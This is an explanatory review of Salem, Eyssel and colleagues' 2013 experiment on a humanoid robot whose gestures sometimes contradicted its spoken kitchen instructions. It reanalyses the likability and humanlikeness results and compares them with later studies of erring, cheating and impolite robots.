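# Robot Gestures, Mistakes and Likability in Salem and Eyssel's "To Err is Human(-like)"

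## What did the researchers want to know about robot gestures?

In *To Err is Human(-like)*, Salem, Eyssel and colleagues (2013) reported that people rated a humanoid robot most likable and most humanlike when about half of its gestures did not match its words. The same people made more mistakes at the household task the robot was guiding them through.

The experiment belongs to social robotics, the study of robots that interact with people in ordinary social settings. People new to these robots often find them hard to work with because they cannot tell what state the robot is in or what it is about to do. A common solution is to give the robot a head, arms and legs, in the hope that people will respond to it much as they respond to each other. This depends on anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to something that is not human.

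Salem and colleagues opened by asking how much of that attribution comes from a robot's looks and how much from its behaviour. Their experiment could address only behaviour, because everyone met the same robot body and only its movements changed from group to group. The results therefore bear on whether movement matters, but not on how it compares with looks.

### Why hand and arm gestures

A co-verbal gesture is a hand or arm movement that a speaker makes together with speech. The robot in this experiment told people where to put kitchenware in a kitchen they did not know, and it used three types of gesture to do so:

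- Deictic gestures point at something, here the place where an object should go.
- Iconic gestures show a shape or a size, such as the outline of a vase.
- Pantomimic gestures act out an action, such as opening the door of the lower cupboard.

When people talk to each other, they use gestures to convey things that are hard to describe in words, especially positions and shapes, and listeners pay close attention to these gestures. That doesn't necessarily mean people want robots to gesture too.

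A 2007 study by Nicole Krämer, Nina Simons and Stefan Kopp gave some evidence that gestures affect how people judge an artificial character. They compared two versions of Max, an animated conversational character, one that gestured while speaking and one that only spoke. People rated Max's emotional state and personality, for instance how aggressive or lively Max seemed, and saw Max more favourably when Max gestured. Kopp later joined the robot project, so the robot experiment partly continues his earlier work with an animated character.

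Salem and colleagues gave two reasons not to assume that the Max result would hold for a robot. A robot's arm has physical limits that an animated arm lacks, which could change how realistic its gestures look. A robot also stands in the same room as the person, who can walk round it or touch it, so the encounter is different. Both reasons are sensible, but neither establishes whether people should respond better or worse to a robot's gestures. A clumsy physical gesture might put people off, or the robot's physical presence might make any gesture more engaging.

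The team used the 2000 version of Honda's humanoid robot, which had no visible facial features. It could not smile, frown or raise an eyebrow, so it had to use its body to express anything beyond its words. Its movement was also limited, with five degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) in each arm, two in the head and one in each hand. The hands could not form many shapes, so the robot presumably outlined a vase mostly with its arms.

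The experiment also addressed a gap in the research. Many experimenters had studied where robots look and how a robot's gaze affects the people around it, but far fewer had studied what robots do with their arms. The experiment did not fully separate gesture from gaze, since the gesturing robot also turned its head to support its gestures (looking right when it pointed right, for example), while the robot that only spoke kept still. Those head movements could therefore explain part of any effect that the experiment credits to gesture. Salem and colleagues accepted this and proposed testing gaze on its own in later work.

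### How to measure whether a robot seems human

The team used an indirect measure of how human a robot seems, because people who are asked outright may answer that it is obviously a robot. The measure comes from social psychology, where researchers developed it to study how people deny humanity to other people.

The psychologist Nick Haslam and colleagues had distinguished two senses in which a person can count as human. Uniquely human traits, such as higher cognition, civility and refinement, set people apart from animals. Human nature traits include emotionality, warmth, desire and openness. Denying someone uniquely human traits likens them to an animal, as when someone calls a group savage, while denying them human nature traits likens them to a machine, cold and interchangeable. Psychologists call this second kind of denial mechanistic dehumanisation.

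If people seem like machines when they are seen as lacking warmth and curiosity, then a robot should seem more human when it is seen as having those traits. Salem and colleagues therefore asked participants how far each of Haslam's ten human nature traits applied to the robot, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The humanlikeness score is the average of the ten answers.

Five of the ten traits on the humanlikeness scale are agreeable: curious, friendly, fun-loving, sociable and trusting. The other five are aggressive, distractible, impatient, jealous and nervous. A robot that seemed jealous and aggressive would score higher on humanlikeness, so the scale does not simply measure approval. This is a strength, though "friendly" and "sociable" overlap with liking.

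The humanlikeness scale is harder to interpret in an experiment about faulty gestures, because distractibility is one of its ten traits. A robot that talks about the upper cupboard while pointing at the floor may well seem distractible. Each extra point on one trait raises the ten-trait average by 0.1, so some of a faulty robot's gain in humanlikeness could come from people accurately describing its faults. Whether this is a problem depends on how one defines humanlikeness, since distractibility is a human trait.

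Later work gives the borrowed measure some support. *National Stereotypes and Robots' Perception* used a dehumanisation scale on four kinds of robot, and the kind of robot made a large difference to how much human nature people attributed to it (a partial eta squared of 0.34, on a range from 0 for no effect to 1). The effect for uniquely human traits was half that size, at 0.17. This is roughly what one would hope for, since the human nature half of the scale contrasts people with machines. Participants attributed the least human nature to the industrial and mechanical robots. But they attributed more of it to a robot classed as "iconic" (a label unrelated to iconic gestures) than to the one classed as human-like, so looking more like a person evidently does not guarantee a higher score.

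Another worry is that the measure covers only half of anthropomorphism. In *Dimensions of Anthropomorphism*, Złotowski, Strasser and Bartneck pointed out that robot researchers had treated anthropomorphism as a single dimension, while research on dehumanisation uses two. They called dehumanisation only "potentially" the reverse of anthropomorphism. On their view, a robot could seem warm and impulsive without seeming civil or intelligent, and the ten traits would measure only the first pair of qualities. A more humanlike robot in the 2013 article is therefore one with more human nature, and the score doesn't show whether people thought it cleverer.

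Salem and colleagues collected three further ratings. Likability was the average of three traits (polite, sympathetic, humble). Shared reality, a term for felt closeness to another, was the average of three questions about how close people felt to the robot, how pleasant the interaction was and how much fun they had. For future contact intentions, the team asked only whether the participant would like to live with the robot. They treated all three ratings as additional signs of anthropomorphism, but it seems better not to. People can be fond of a car without thinking it nervous or curious, and they can see a colleague as fully human without wanting to live with them. Liking a robot and seeing it as humanlike may go together, but that needs to be tested.

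### The team and its papers

Friederike Eyssel, the social psychologist among the five authors, knew the dehumanisation research well. She took her doctorate in psychology at Bielefeld University in 2007 and went on to lead a group there on gender and emotion in interactive technology. Her interests included sexism, dehumanisation and the reduction of prejudice as well as social robots. She had also worked on a similar question in *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior* (Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger, 2011), which studied how a robot's predictability relates to anthropomorphism.

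The other four researchers came from different fields. Maha Salem, the first author, was a computer scientist completing a doctorate on robot gesture. Katharina Rohlfing was a linguist, and Kopp built computer models of conversational behaviour. Frank Joublin, a neuroscientist by training, worked at the Honda Research Institute Europe, which supported the project together with a Bielefeld research centre. Given her background, Eyssel probably contributed much of the psychological half of the design, but the five authors described the design as joint work, and she and Kopp had already published together in 2010 on the gestures of virtual characters.

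The project produced several publications in quick succession, and they are easy to miscount.

All five authors first reported this experiment in a paper at a social robotics conference held in Amsterdam on 24 and 25 November 2011. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the conference's contents in *3rd ICSR 2011* (2011). In 2012 Salem, Kopp, Rohlfing and Joublin published a paper with Ipke Wachsmuth on the software that generated the gestures. The software planned speech and arm movement together and produced both while the robot was running. In her doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Motorics*, Salem (2012) explained that the gestures did not have to come from a fixed stock of movements and that a scheduler kept them in time with the words. The journal article, published online on 31 May 2013, also reports that people did worse at the task when the gestures were mismatched.

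The 2011 conference paper and the 2013 article report one experiment, almost certainly with the same participants. The 2013 article does not say this explicitly, but the robot, the three versions of its behaviour, the four ratings and the surprising result are the same in both, and the two abstracts share whole sentences. The 2013 article also reprints its picture of the laboratory from the earlier paper and never describes its experiment as a repeat of an earlier one. The finding therefore rests on a single group of 62 people, and anyone who cites both papers as independent support is counting those people twice.

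Another conference paper, *A Friendly Gesture* (Salem, Rohlfing and colleagues, 2011), describes two experiments with the Honda robot. People again rated the robot more favourably when it gestured, and the effect was stronger when the researchers had explicitly asked them to pay attention to the robot. Salem counted only two experiments in the dissertation, including the one with mismatched gestures, so most likely the experiments in this paper overlap with those in the other papers and the Bielefeld work on this robot comes to two experiments in total.

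### What the researchers predicted

The experiment compared three versions of the robot. In the speech-only condition it gave its instructions without moving. In the matching condition it gave the same instructions with gestures that fitted them. In the mismatched condition the words were again the same, but a little over half of the gestures did not fit. (The published papers call these unimodal, congruent multimodal and incongruent multimodal.)

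The mismatched condition helps test why people might prefer a robot that gestures. If they preferred a robot with matching gestures to one with none, they might have liked the gesturing itself or the more helpful directions. Mismatched gestures are a poor guide to where the eggcup goes, so if people still preferred the robot that made them, helpfulness could hardly be the whole explanation. Salem and colleagues included some matching gestures in this condition so that the robot would not lose all credibility after a few instructions. They added that mismatched gestures make a robot less predictable, which by one theory can lead people to see it as more human.

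They set out three hypotheses:

1. People who get speech with gestures, matching or mismatched, will judge the robot more positively and anthropomorphise it more than people who get speech alone.
2. People will prefer a robot that occasionally makes a mismatched gesture to a robot that makes no gestures.
3. People who get mismatched gestures will do worse at the task than people in either of the other two conditions.

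The second hypothesis adds little to the first logically, since the first already covers mismatched gestures, but it is the bolder claim. Research with Max had shown that people like a gesturing character better than a still one. That is some reason to expect the same of a robot whose gestures make sense, but a much weaker reason to expect it of a robot whose gestures are wrong. "Occasionally" also understates how often the robot's gestures were wrong, since mismatches outnumbered matches.

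The three conditions allow three pairwise comparisons. For ratings of the robot, the hypotheses compare the speech-only condition with the matching and mismatched conditions, but don't compare those two with each other. The researchers did not predict that people would rate the mismatched robot above the one that gestured correctly, and they called this result surprising and at first sight counterintuitive. Their remark about predictability shows that they had a theory that could have led to this prediction, but they published the remark after the results were in and did not turn the theory into a hypothesis. The part of the finding behind the article's title is therefore an unplanned observation, and it needs stronger support, from the numbers or a new experiment, than a result they had predicted.

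## What happened in the experiment, and what do the numbers show?

Salem and colleagues recruited 62 native German speakers at Bielefeld University, 32 women and 30 men, aged 20 to 61. Most had almost no experience with robots, rating their experience at 1.35 out of 5 on average. The team randomly assigned each person to one of the three versions of the robot, keeping the groups balanced by gender and age.

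### A session with the robot

Participants came one at a time to a robot laboratory set up as a kitchen. The cover story was that a friend was moving house and needed help unpacking a box. The box held nine items: a thermos flask, a sieve, a ladle, a vase, an eggcup, two chopping boards and two bowls. The robot would explain where each one went. Participants who did not understand an instruction were to leave the item on a side table rather than guess. The experimenter then left the room.

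The robot greeted the participant, introduced the task and gave its instructions one by one, such as "Please take the eggcup, then open the right drawer, and place it inside." When the participant had put the item away and returned to stand in front of the robot, it gave the next instruction. After the ninth item, the robot thanked the participant and said goodbye. The encounter took about five minutes, and the participant then filled in the questionnaire outside the laboratory.

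This was partly a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person controls some or all of what the machine does. The experimenter watched from the next room and triggered each instruction, in a fixed order, once the participant was in position. The robot generated the speech and movement by itself, without adapting to anything the participant did.

All 62 people heard the same words in the same neutral synthetic voice. In the speech-only condition, the robot did not move, even to greet them. In the matching condition, it made 21 gestures over the nine instructions, all fitting the words, and it also gestured during the greeting and the farewell. In the mismatched condition, it also made 21 gestures, but eleven of them did not fit the words. The researchers give the example of a robot that says "put it up there" while pointing down.

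In every condition, the robot's spoken instructions named the right place, even when its gestures didn't match them, so a participant who ignored its arms could have put everything away correctly.

### Mistakes in the task

The researchers counted an item as an error if it ended up in the wrong place or on the side table. They reported errors as percentages and did not give the size of each group. The percentages correspond very closely to whole numbers of errors if the groups had 20, 21 and 21 people, so the counts in this table are based on those sizes.

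| | Speech-only | Matching | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published error rate | 2.78% | 2.65% | 11.12% |
| Implied errors | 5 of 180 | 5 of 189 | 21 of 189 |
| Implied items left on the side table | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Self-rated competence, mean (standard deviation) | 4.60 (0.50) | 4.67 (0.58) | 4.05 (0.81) |

The competence ratings support the same group sizes. Twenty whole-number answers can average 4.60 but 21 cannot, and the reverse is true of 4.67.

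People with the mismatched robot made about one mistake each, while the other two groups made about one mistake for every four people. The difference was statistically significant against both the speech-only group, whose robot stood still, and the matching group, whose robot gestured correctly. The effect sizes (r) were 0.38 and 0.39, which are medium by the usual conventions. This is the best-supported result in the article, because the researchers had predicted it and it holds against both groups.

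Matching gestures did not measurably help. People who saw them made five errors, the same number as the group that only heard the instructions. There was little room for improvement, because that group got 175 of 180 placements right without gestures.

It is less clear how the mismatched gestures caused the mistakes. People may have followed the robot's arm instead of its words, or the contradiction may have confused them. Eighteen of the 21 errors were misplaced items and three were items left on the side table, which suggests that people usually thought they had understood, or guessed despite being told not to. The article does not report whether the misplaced items ended up where the robot had pointed, but knowing this would help to show which explanation is right.

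Participants also seem to have had some idea of how well they had done. Those with the mismatched robot rated their own competence significantly lower than either of the other groups did. Across all participants, those who made more errors tended to rate themselves lower (a correlation of −0.41). That correlation pools the three groups, so part of it may only reflect the mismatched group's higher errors and lower self-ratings. None of the published questionnaire items covered how competent or reliable the robot was, so the results do not show whether participants also held the robot responsible.

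### The ratings

All four ratings ran from 1 to 5. The table gives each group's mean, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the result of the overall test for a difference among the three groups.

| Rating and items | Speech-only | Matching | Mismatched | Overall test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness (curious, friendly, fun-loving, sociable, trusting, aggressive, distractible, impatient, jealous, nervous) | 1.98 (0.58) | 2.15 (0.58) | 2.55 (0.68) | F(2,58) = 4.63, p = 0.01 |
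| Likability (polite, sympathetic, humble) | 3.69 (0.97) | 3.92 (0.81) | 4.36 (0.59) | F(2,59) = 3.65, p = 0.03 |
| Shared reality (closeness, pleasantness, fun) | 3.23 (0.93) | 3.75 (0.76) | 3.92 (0.70) | F(2,59) = 4.06, p = 0.02 |
| Future contact intentions (would like to live with the robot) | 2.63 (1.30) | 2.95 (1.40) | 3.90 (1.14) | F(2,58) = 5.43, p < 0.01 |

The order is the same in every row, with speech-only lowest and mismatched highest. This is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the same people gave all four ratings, and someone who enjoyed the session would probably rate the robot higher on most of them.

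Running four tests also raises the chance of a false positive. *Crisis Ahead?*, a review of replication problems in research on human-robot interaction, gives the example of five tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, which together carry a 23 per cent chance of at least one false positive. For four independent tests, the chance is about 19 per cent. This is a minor concern here because all four overall tests still pass when the Holm correction, a standard method that sets stricter thresholds for the smallest p-values, is applied to the published F values. The three robots very probably did not all make the same impression.

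The overall tests do not show which groups differ, so the team compared the groups in pairs, using Tukey's test to allow for the number of comparisons. The next table gives the published p-values. The article gives no effect sizes for the ratings, so those in the table are calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Each is the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of answers within the two groups. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

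| Rating | Matching against speech-only | Mismatched against speech-only | Mismatched against matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | 0.3, not significant | 0.9, p < 0.01 | 0.6, not significant |
| Likability | 0.3, not significant | 0.8, p = 0.01 | 0.6, not significant |
| Shared reality | 0.6, p = 0.06 | 0.8, p = 0.01 | 0.2, not significant |
| Future contact intentions | 0.2, not significant | 1.0, p < 0.01 | 0.7, p = 0.05 |

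All the clear differences were between the mismatched robot and the robot that stood still. Participants did not rate the matching robot significantly higher than the still one on any question. They came close to rating the mismatched robot significantly higher than the matching one only on the question about living with the robot, where the p-value rounded to 0.05. Salem and colleagues called that difference remarkable, then wrote a paragraph later that no comparison between the two gesturing robots was significant at the 5 per cent level. Both statements are defensible, but the result could have crossed the threshold if one participant had answered one point differently.

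Shared reality ratings rose by 0.69 points from the still robot to the one with mismatched gestures, and three quarters of that rise (0.52 points) had already appeared with matching gestures. For the other three ratings, most of the rise came between matching and mismatched gestures. Feeling close to the robot and having fun with it may therefore depend mainly on whether it moves at all, although groups of this size provide only weak evidence of such a difference.

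### Did the results confirm the predictions?

The researchers wrote in the abstract that "the results confirm our predictions" and that people rated the robot higher on all four measures when it gestured. They added that the effect was "particularly pronounced" when some of the gestures did not match. Someone who read only the abstract would assume that correct gestures improved the ratings and that incorrect ones improved them further.

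The results supported the prediction about mistakes and the prediction that people would rate a robot with some mismatched gestures above one with none. The remaining prediction was that people would rate a gesturing robot higher whether or not its gestures matched. The evidence supports this only for mismatched gestures. For matching gestures, the team found what they called a trend and counted it as support.

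The abstract is right on one reading, which is that gesturing robots in general did better. To test this, the two gesturing groups can be averaged and compared with the speech-only group. The article does not report this comparison, but its published figures give a p-value below 0.05 on all four ratings. However, the mismatched group supplies most of the difference on three of the four, so the result is weak evidence about a robot whose gestures match its speech, which is presumably the kind most designers want to build.

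The full article is clearer than its abstract about the limits of the result. In the discussion, the team wrote that the advantage of gesturing was significant only when they compared the mismatched robot with the speech-only one. But they then wrote that the mismatched robot was also rated more positively than the matching one, and that people "even favor" partly mismatched behaviour. The mismatched robot did have higher average ratings than the matching one, but the tests do not establish that people preferred it.

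### Which comparison isolates the effect of error?

The mismatched robot differed from the speech-only robot in several ways. It moved its arms and turned its head, it gestured while saying hello and goodbye, and about half of its gestures were wrong. Any of these differences could have raised its ratings. A robot that stands completely still while it talks may seem lifeless. If so, almost any movement would be an improvement.

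The matching and mismatched robots both moved their arms and heads, gestured during the greeting and farewell, and made the same number of gestures. They differed in whether the gestures fitted the words. A claim that errors make a robot more likable or more humanlike therefore has to rest on the comparison between these two robots, where the evidence is weakest.

The mismatched robot averaged 4.36 for likability and the matching robot 3.92, a difference of 0.44 points. The standard deviations were 0.59 and 0.81, or about 0.71 combined. Dividing the difference by 0.71 gives a moderate effect size of about 0.6. But with 21 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 0.9 points. The data are therefore compatible with errors having no effect on likability or a large one.

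The experiment was too small to detect moderate effects reliably. With 21 people in each group, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect size was about 0.9 or larger. If the true effect were 0.6, an ordinary two-group test would miss it about half the time, and Tukey's stricter test would miss it about two times in three. Detecting an effect of 0.6 reliably takes about 45 people per group. The lack of significance is therefore not evidence that errors have no effect.

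Effects in this field may well be smaller than 0.6. *Crisis Ahead?* cites a summary of a century of social psychology in which the average effect was a correlation of 0.21, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.43. An experiment with groups of 21 would detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time. The Bielefeld experiment was not small for its field, though. It had 62 participants, split into three groups, while *Crisis Ahead?* lists meta-analyses of robot studies in which the median sample was between 21 and 37 people.

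When a small study does find a significant effect, its estimate also tends to be too large, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small sample. *Crisis Ahead?* describes a team who doubted their own robot experiment with 42 people and reran it in three versions, with 140, 200 and 396 people. Most of the original results did not reappear in any version. The effect of 0.7 on wanting to live with the robot, the only significant difference between the two gesturing robots, might shrink in a larger sample.

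### What the scales can and cannot show

The mismatched robot was rated the most humanlike of the three, but its average of 2.55 was still below the scale's midpoint of 3, as were the other two averages. Participants seem to have mostly disagreed that the robot had human nature traits.

That reading is probably too harsh, because half of the ten traits are unflattering. Someone who rated the robot 4 on every pleasant trait and 1 on every unpleasant one would give it an average of 2.5, almost exactly the mismatched group's score. A low average could therefore come from people who found the robot friendly and curious but not jealous.

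The same mixture makes the increase hard to interpret. The gap of 0.40 between the matching and mismatched robots equals a total of four scale points across ten traits. The article reports only the average, so readers can't tell whether those points came from the pleasant traits or the unflattering ones.

The likability score does not include a direct question about whether people liked the robot. Two of its three items, "polite" and "humble", appear as uniquely human traits in *The Impact of Sexualized Video Game Content and Cognitive Load*, a study of how people judge a victim and a perpetrator of rape. The likability score may therefore partly measure this side of humanness, which the humanlikeness score leaves out, so the two scores do not cleanly separate liking from humanlikeness. The third item, "sympathetic", may be closer to a measure of liking, because the participants spoke German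 and may have read the word *sympathisch*, which means "likeable".

Participants' answers were reasonably consistent within each of the three multi-item scores. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency that normally runs from 0 to 1, was 0.78 for humanlikeness, 0.73 for likability and 0.78 for shared reality, and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. Future contact intentions rest on a single question, so they can't be checked this way. The question, which asks about living with the robot, is also a strange one to answer after five minutes. A person might say yes out of affection, out of curiosity or because a household assistant sounds useful.

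Salem and colleagues noted that their participants were novices who spent a short time with one model of robot, and thought that repeated sessions might turn out differently. They wanted the experiment tried with other robots, including ones without a human shape, and with a robot that responds to the person in front of it. They also expected the result to depend on whether the task required the robot to be correct and reliable. In their kitchen task, the worst outcome was an eggcup in the wrong drawer, and a robot that points the wrong way is easier to like when little depends on its accuracy.

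## Do people like a robot more when it makes mistakes?

Salem and colleagues offered two explanations for the high ratings of the robot with mismatched gestures, and later researchers added a third from the psychology of human blunders. The Bielefeld data can't show which explanation is right, or even that people preferred the mismatched robot to the one that gestured correctly. Later experiments with faulty robots can help answer both questions.

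### Why errors might help

One explanation is based on the robot's unpredictability. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people anthropomorphise partly out of effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict their surroundings. An unpredictable machine makes people uneasy. Treating it as something with intentions reduces the unease, because people who think "it wants to confuse me" can explain what the robot's arm just did and have some idea of what it will do next.

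Some participants seem to have reasoned this way. After the session, several people from the mismatched group approached the experimenter to say that the robot was "cheeky" or was "trying to fool" them. Salem and colleagues didn't report how many people said this, and none of their published questionnaire items covered intentions or predictability, so we can't check whether the people who thought the robot was playing tricks also gave it the high ratings.

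The article's other explanation is that people took the wrong gestures for imperfections, which made the robot seem less like a machine and therefore more likable. This is hard to reconcile with the remarks about fooling, because someone who thinks the robot is teasing them does not think it has made a mistake. If most of the group thought they were being teased, then most of them did not see the robot in "To Err is Human(-like)" as making mistakes.

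*To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017) later brought the pratfall effect into the discussion. Elliot Aronson and colleagues described this effect, named after a comic fall, in 1966. They found that a competent person can become more attractive to others after a small blunder, and suggested that very able people can seem superhuman and distant until a mistake makes them seem more human. Mirnig and colleagues argued that robots are in a similar position because the media usually present them as flawless.

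The pratfall effect only applies to someone who otherwise seems highly competent. The Bielefeld robot may have met that condition, since its spoken instructions were always right. But it made eleven wrong gestures in five minutes, which is a lot to count as a small blunder.

These explanations predict different things. If effectance motivation is the cause, people should see more intentions in an unpredictable robot, but they may not like it more, since being fooled can be annoying. If imperfection makes a robot more likable by making it seem more human, ratings of liking and humanlikeness should rise together. If the pratfall effect carries over to robots, an error should make a robot more likable only after it has impressed people.

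### Eight errors in twelve minutes

Before their experiment, Mirnig and colleagues studied a large collection of videos of robots making accidental errors and sorted the errors into two kinds. A social norm violation occurs when an interaction departs from the course people expect, such as when a robot bartender signals that it has understood an order and then asks for the order again. A technical failure is a visible malfunction, such as a robot losing its grip on an object. An expert might call both of these technical failures, so the researchers classified each error by how it most likely looks to the person facing the robot.

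Mirnig and colleagues counted a mismatched gesture as a social norm violation, because people do not expect a speaker's words and hands to contradict each other. In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of 52 studies, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) classified the Bielefeld experiment the same way and found few others that looked at norm violations. The label fits participants who thought the robot was being cheeky better than those who thought its arm was broken, and nobody knows how many thought the arm was broken.

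For the 2017 experiment, Mirnig and colleagues recruited 45 people, mostly students, to talk with a NAO, a small humanoid robot that a hidden researcher controlled. The robot first interviewed them and then gave them building tasks with Lego. For 24 people it made no errors. For the other 21 it made eight errors in about twelve minutes, four of each kind. During the interview it interrupted an answer, fell silent for 15 seconds, broke off in the middle of a word and repeated one question six times. In the Lego session it fell silent again, got stuck on the word "yellow", failed to grasp a board and told the participant to throw three blocks on the floor. (Of the 19 people whose sessions were on video, 17 threw the blocks and the other two bent down and placed them there.)

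Both versions of the robot talked and moved, so this experiment avoids the main problem with comparing the mismatched Bielefeld robot to one that stood still. Participants rated the NAO on three scales from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Eight errors, mean (standard deviation) | No errors, mean (standard deviation) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 4.30 (0.49) | 3.93 (0.70) | 0.044 |
| Anthropomorphism | 1.97 (0.66) | 2.33 (0.78) | 0.109 |
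| Perceived intelligence | 3.33 (0.62) | 3.23 (0.76) | 0.723 |

The difference in likability is about 0.6 standard deviations, almost the same as the gap between the mismatched and matching robots at Bielefeld. Neither result is strong alone, because the Bielefeld gap was not significant and the other result's p-value of 0.044 is above the threshold of about 0.017 that a simple correction for three tests requires. The two results are more convincing together. Their average effect is 0.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 1.0. This average combines different questionnaires and different errors, and with samples this small the true effect is probably smaller. Still, this is the best evidence that some harmless errors make a robot more likable.

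Mirnig and colleagues had predicted that people would see the faulty robot as more humanlike, but its average anthropomorphism rating was 0.36 points lower. The difference was not significant. Its confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.80 points to a rise of 0.08, so any rise is probably small. At Bielefeld, the robot with mismatched gestures had the higher average.

Some of this disagreement may come from the scales. A faulty robot could gain points on the Bielefeld scale for seeming distractible. Mirnig and colleagues used a scale that runs from "fake" to "natural", and a robot repeating "yellow, yellow, yellow" sounds fake. They also suggested that their robot's mostly random gestures might have weakened any effect on anthropomorphism.

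People liked the faulty NAO more but didn't find it more humanlike. This counts against the imperfection explanation, in which mistakes make a robot likable by making it seem less like a machine. It also counts against the pratfall effect as applied to robots by Mirnig and colleagues, who expected people to like a faulty robot more because it seemed more humanlike. One participant told them that a robot with no faults would have been scary because it would be "too human-like", whereas the imperfection explanation says that faults make a robot seem more human.

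Participants also probably did not start out in awe of the robot. When the robot asked them for three properties they associated with robots, three people mentioned precision or reliability, one added that robots do what they are meant to if programmed correctly, and one answered that robots often make errors. Mirnig and colleagues took this as confirmation that people assume robots work without error. But most answers described robots as mechanical, electronic or useful, which does not show that people expected perfection.

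A simpler possibility is that the errors were funny and made a five- or twelve-minute session with the robot more entertaining. The 19 people on video smiled or laughed 59 times in response to the errors, about three times per person. When asked afterwards about the mistakes, ten people gave positive answers and seven gave negative ones, such as "unpleasant" and "confusing". The laughter is hard to interpret because the team did not code the videos of the error-free robot for comparison, and they interpreted some of the laughter about the block-throwing request as slight discomfort.

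### Enjoyable but less competent

An experiment by Ragni, Rudenko and colleagues (2016), in *Errare humanum est*, fits that possibility. People competed against a robot in a reasoning task and a memory task. According to Mirnig and colleagues, participants enjoyed the interaction more when the robot made errors, but rated it less competent, less reliable and less intelligent, and did significantly worse at the tasks. In the Bielefeld experiment, people also made more mistakes with the robot they rated highest.

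Mirnig and colleagues seem wrong to read the lower competence ratings as further confirmation of the pratfall effect. The effect concerns how much people like someone who has blundered, and we would expect mistakes to lower perceived competence whether or not it exists. People may also have more fun competing against a robot that makes mistakes because they have a better chance of beating it, which doesn't mean they like the robot more.

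A better test would vary how capable the robot seems before it errs. Honig and Oron-Gilad describe an experiment by Gompei and Umemuro that comes close. When a robot made speech errors on the first day people met it, its familiarity rating did not change, but when it made its first speech error on the second day, the rating rose moderately. This fits the pratfall effect if familiarity is close enough to liking and a faultless first day counts as competence.

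In another experiment described in the same review, by contrast, Cha and colleagues found that people thought a robot with conversational speech was more capable than one with purely functional speech until the robots made an error. After that, they thought it was less capable. The experiment measured perceived capability rather than liking, but it suggests that a good first impression can make an error more damaging.

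### When does an odd robot seem to have intentions?

Effectance motivation is the explanation that best fits the "cheeky" remarks, and some experiments on cheating robots are relevant to it. Short, Hart, Vu and Scassellati ran the original experiment at Yale in 2010. Hart's lecture slides, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, describe the design. In the control condition, the robot played 20 rounds of rock-paper-scissors. In one cheating condition, it announced the wrong result in three rounds. In the other, it changed its hand gesture after seeing that it had lost.

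People spoke more to the cheating robots than to the fair one. The false announcements confused people, who tended to take them for a malfunction. When the robot changed its gesture, people thought it was cheating on purpose and reacted with surprise, amusement and occasionally anger. Both kinds of cheating gave the robot the same undeserved win, so the difference in reactions must come from how it cheated.

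This may help explain the Bielefeld result, where the robot's words were always right but its gestures were sometimes wrong. If people are more likely to see a wrong movement as deliberate than a wrong sentence, a robot that pointed at the floor while talking about the upper cupboard could easily seem to be teasing. A robot that pointed correctly but said the wrong thing might have seemed merely broken, though the experiment did not include that condition.

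Unpredictability alone does not seem to be enough, though. In a follow-up to the 2010 experiment, described in *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020), the robot sometimes changed its gesture to lose or tie. These changes were at least as strange as cheating to win, yet people were more likely to treat the robot as an agent, something that acts on purpose, when it cheated to win.

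Yasuda and colleagues then asked whether any breach of social norms would have the same effect. They had 80 people, in four groups of 20, play 30 rounds each against a NAO. Twice in the middle of the game, after losing a round, the robot cheated, cursed or insulted the player, depending on the group, or, in the control group, announced that it needed to stretch its hand. Cheating, cursing and insults all produced strong emotional reactions. But in written answers after the game, only the cheating group described the robot as an agent, or as having beliefs, intentions or desires, significantly more often than the control group did.

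Cheating did not differ significantly from cursing or insults on those measures, so the experiment does not show that cheating has a special effect. It does suggest that a robot can startle people without giving them a lasting sense that it has a mind. For that, people may need to recognise a motive, such as wanting to win. The Bielefeld robot gained nothing by pointing the wrong way, though some participants apparently thought it enjoyed the joke.

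Effectance motivation is therefore still a plausible explanation for the humanlikeness ratings, but it doesn't explain the likability ratings. People can evidently see intentions in a robot without being pleased with it. In the 2020 experiment, cheating did the most to make the robot seem like an agent, but it also provoked more anger, confusion and surprise than cursing and insults, which mostly amused people.

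### When the error spoils the task

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026), which reports two studies with a total of 59 engineering students and robots that did not look human. In one, a robot arm fetched coloured cubes for 30 students to stack in a given pattern. In the other, 29 students used the camera on a small wheeled robot to read a letter in each of three rooms and form a word.

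Every student used four versions of the robot, which was either polite or strict and worked either correctly or with errors. The polite robot introduced itself on a screen and let the student choose the next cube or room, while the strict robot offered no choice. After each version, students rated enjoyment, satisfaction and trust from 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Polite, correct | Strict, correct | Polite, erring | Strict, erring |
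|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: enjoyment | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Arm: satisfaction | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Arm: trust | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Wheeled robot: enjoyment | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Wheeled robot: satisfaction | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wheeled robot: trust | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Kumar and colleagues wrote in their abstract that in both studies students rated the correct but strict robot above the polite one that erred. The results for the arm strongly support this, with p below 0.0001 on all three ratings. But the results for the wheeled robot don't, as the p-values were between 0.92 and 1.00 and the median for enjoyment was higher for the polite robot that erred.

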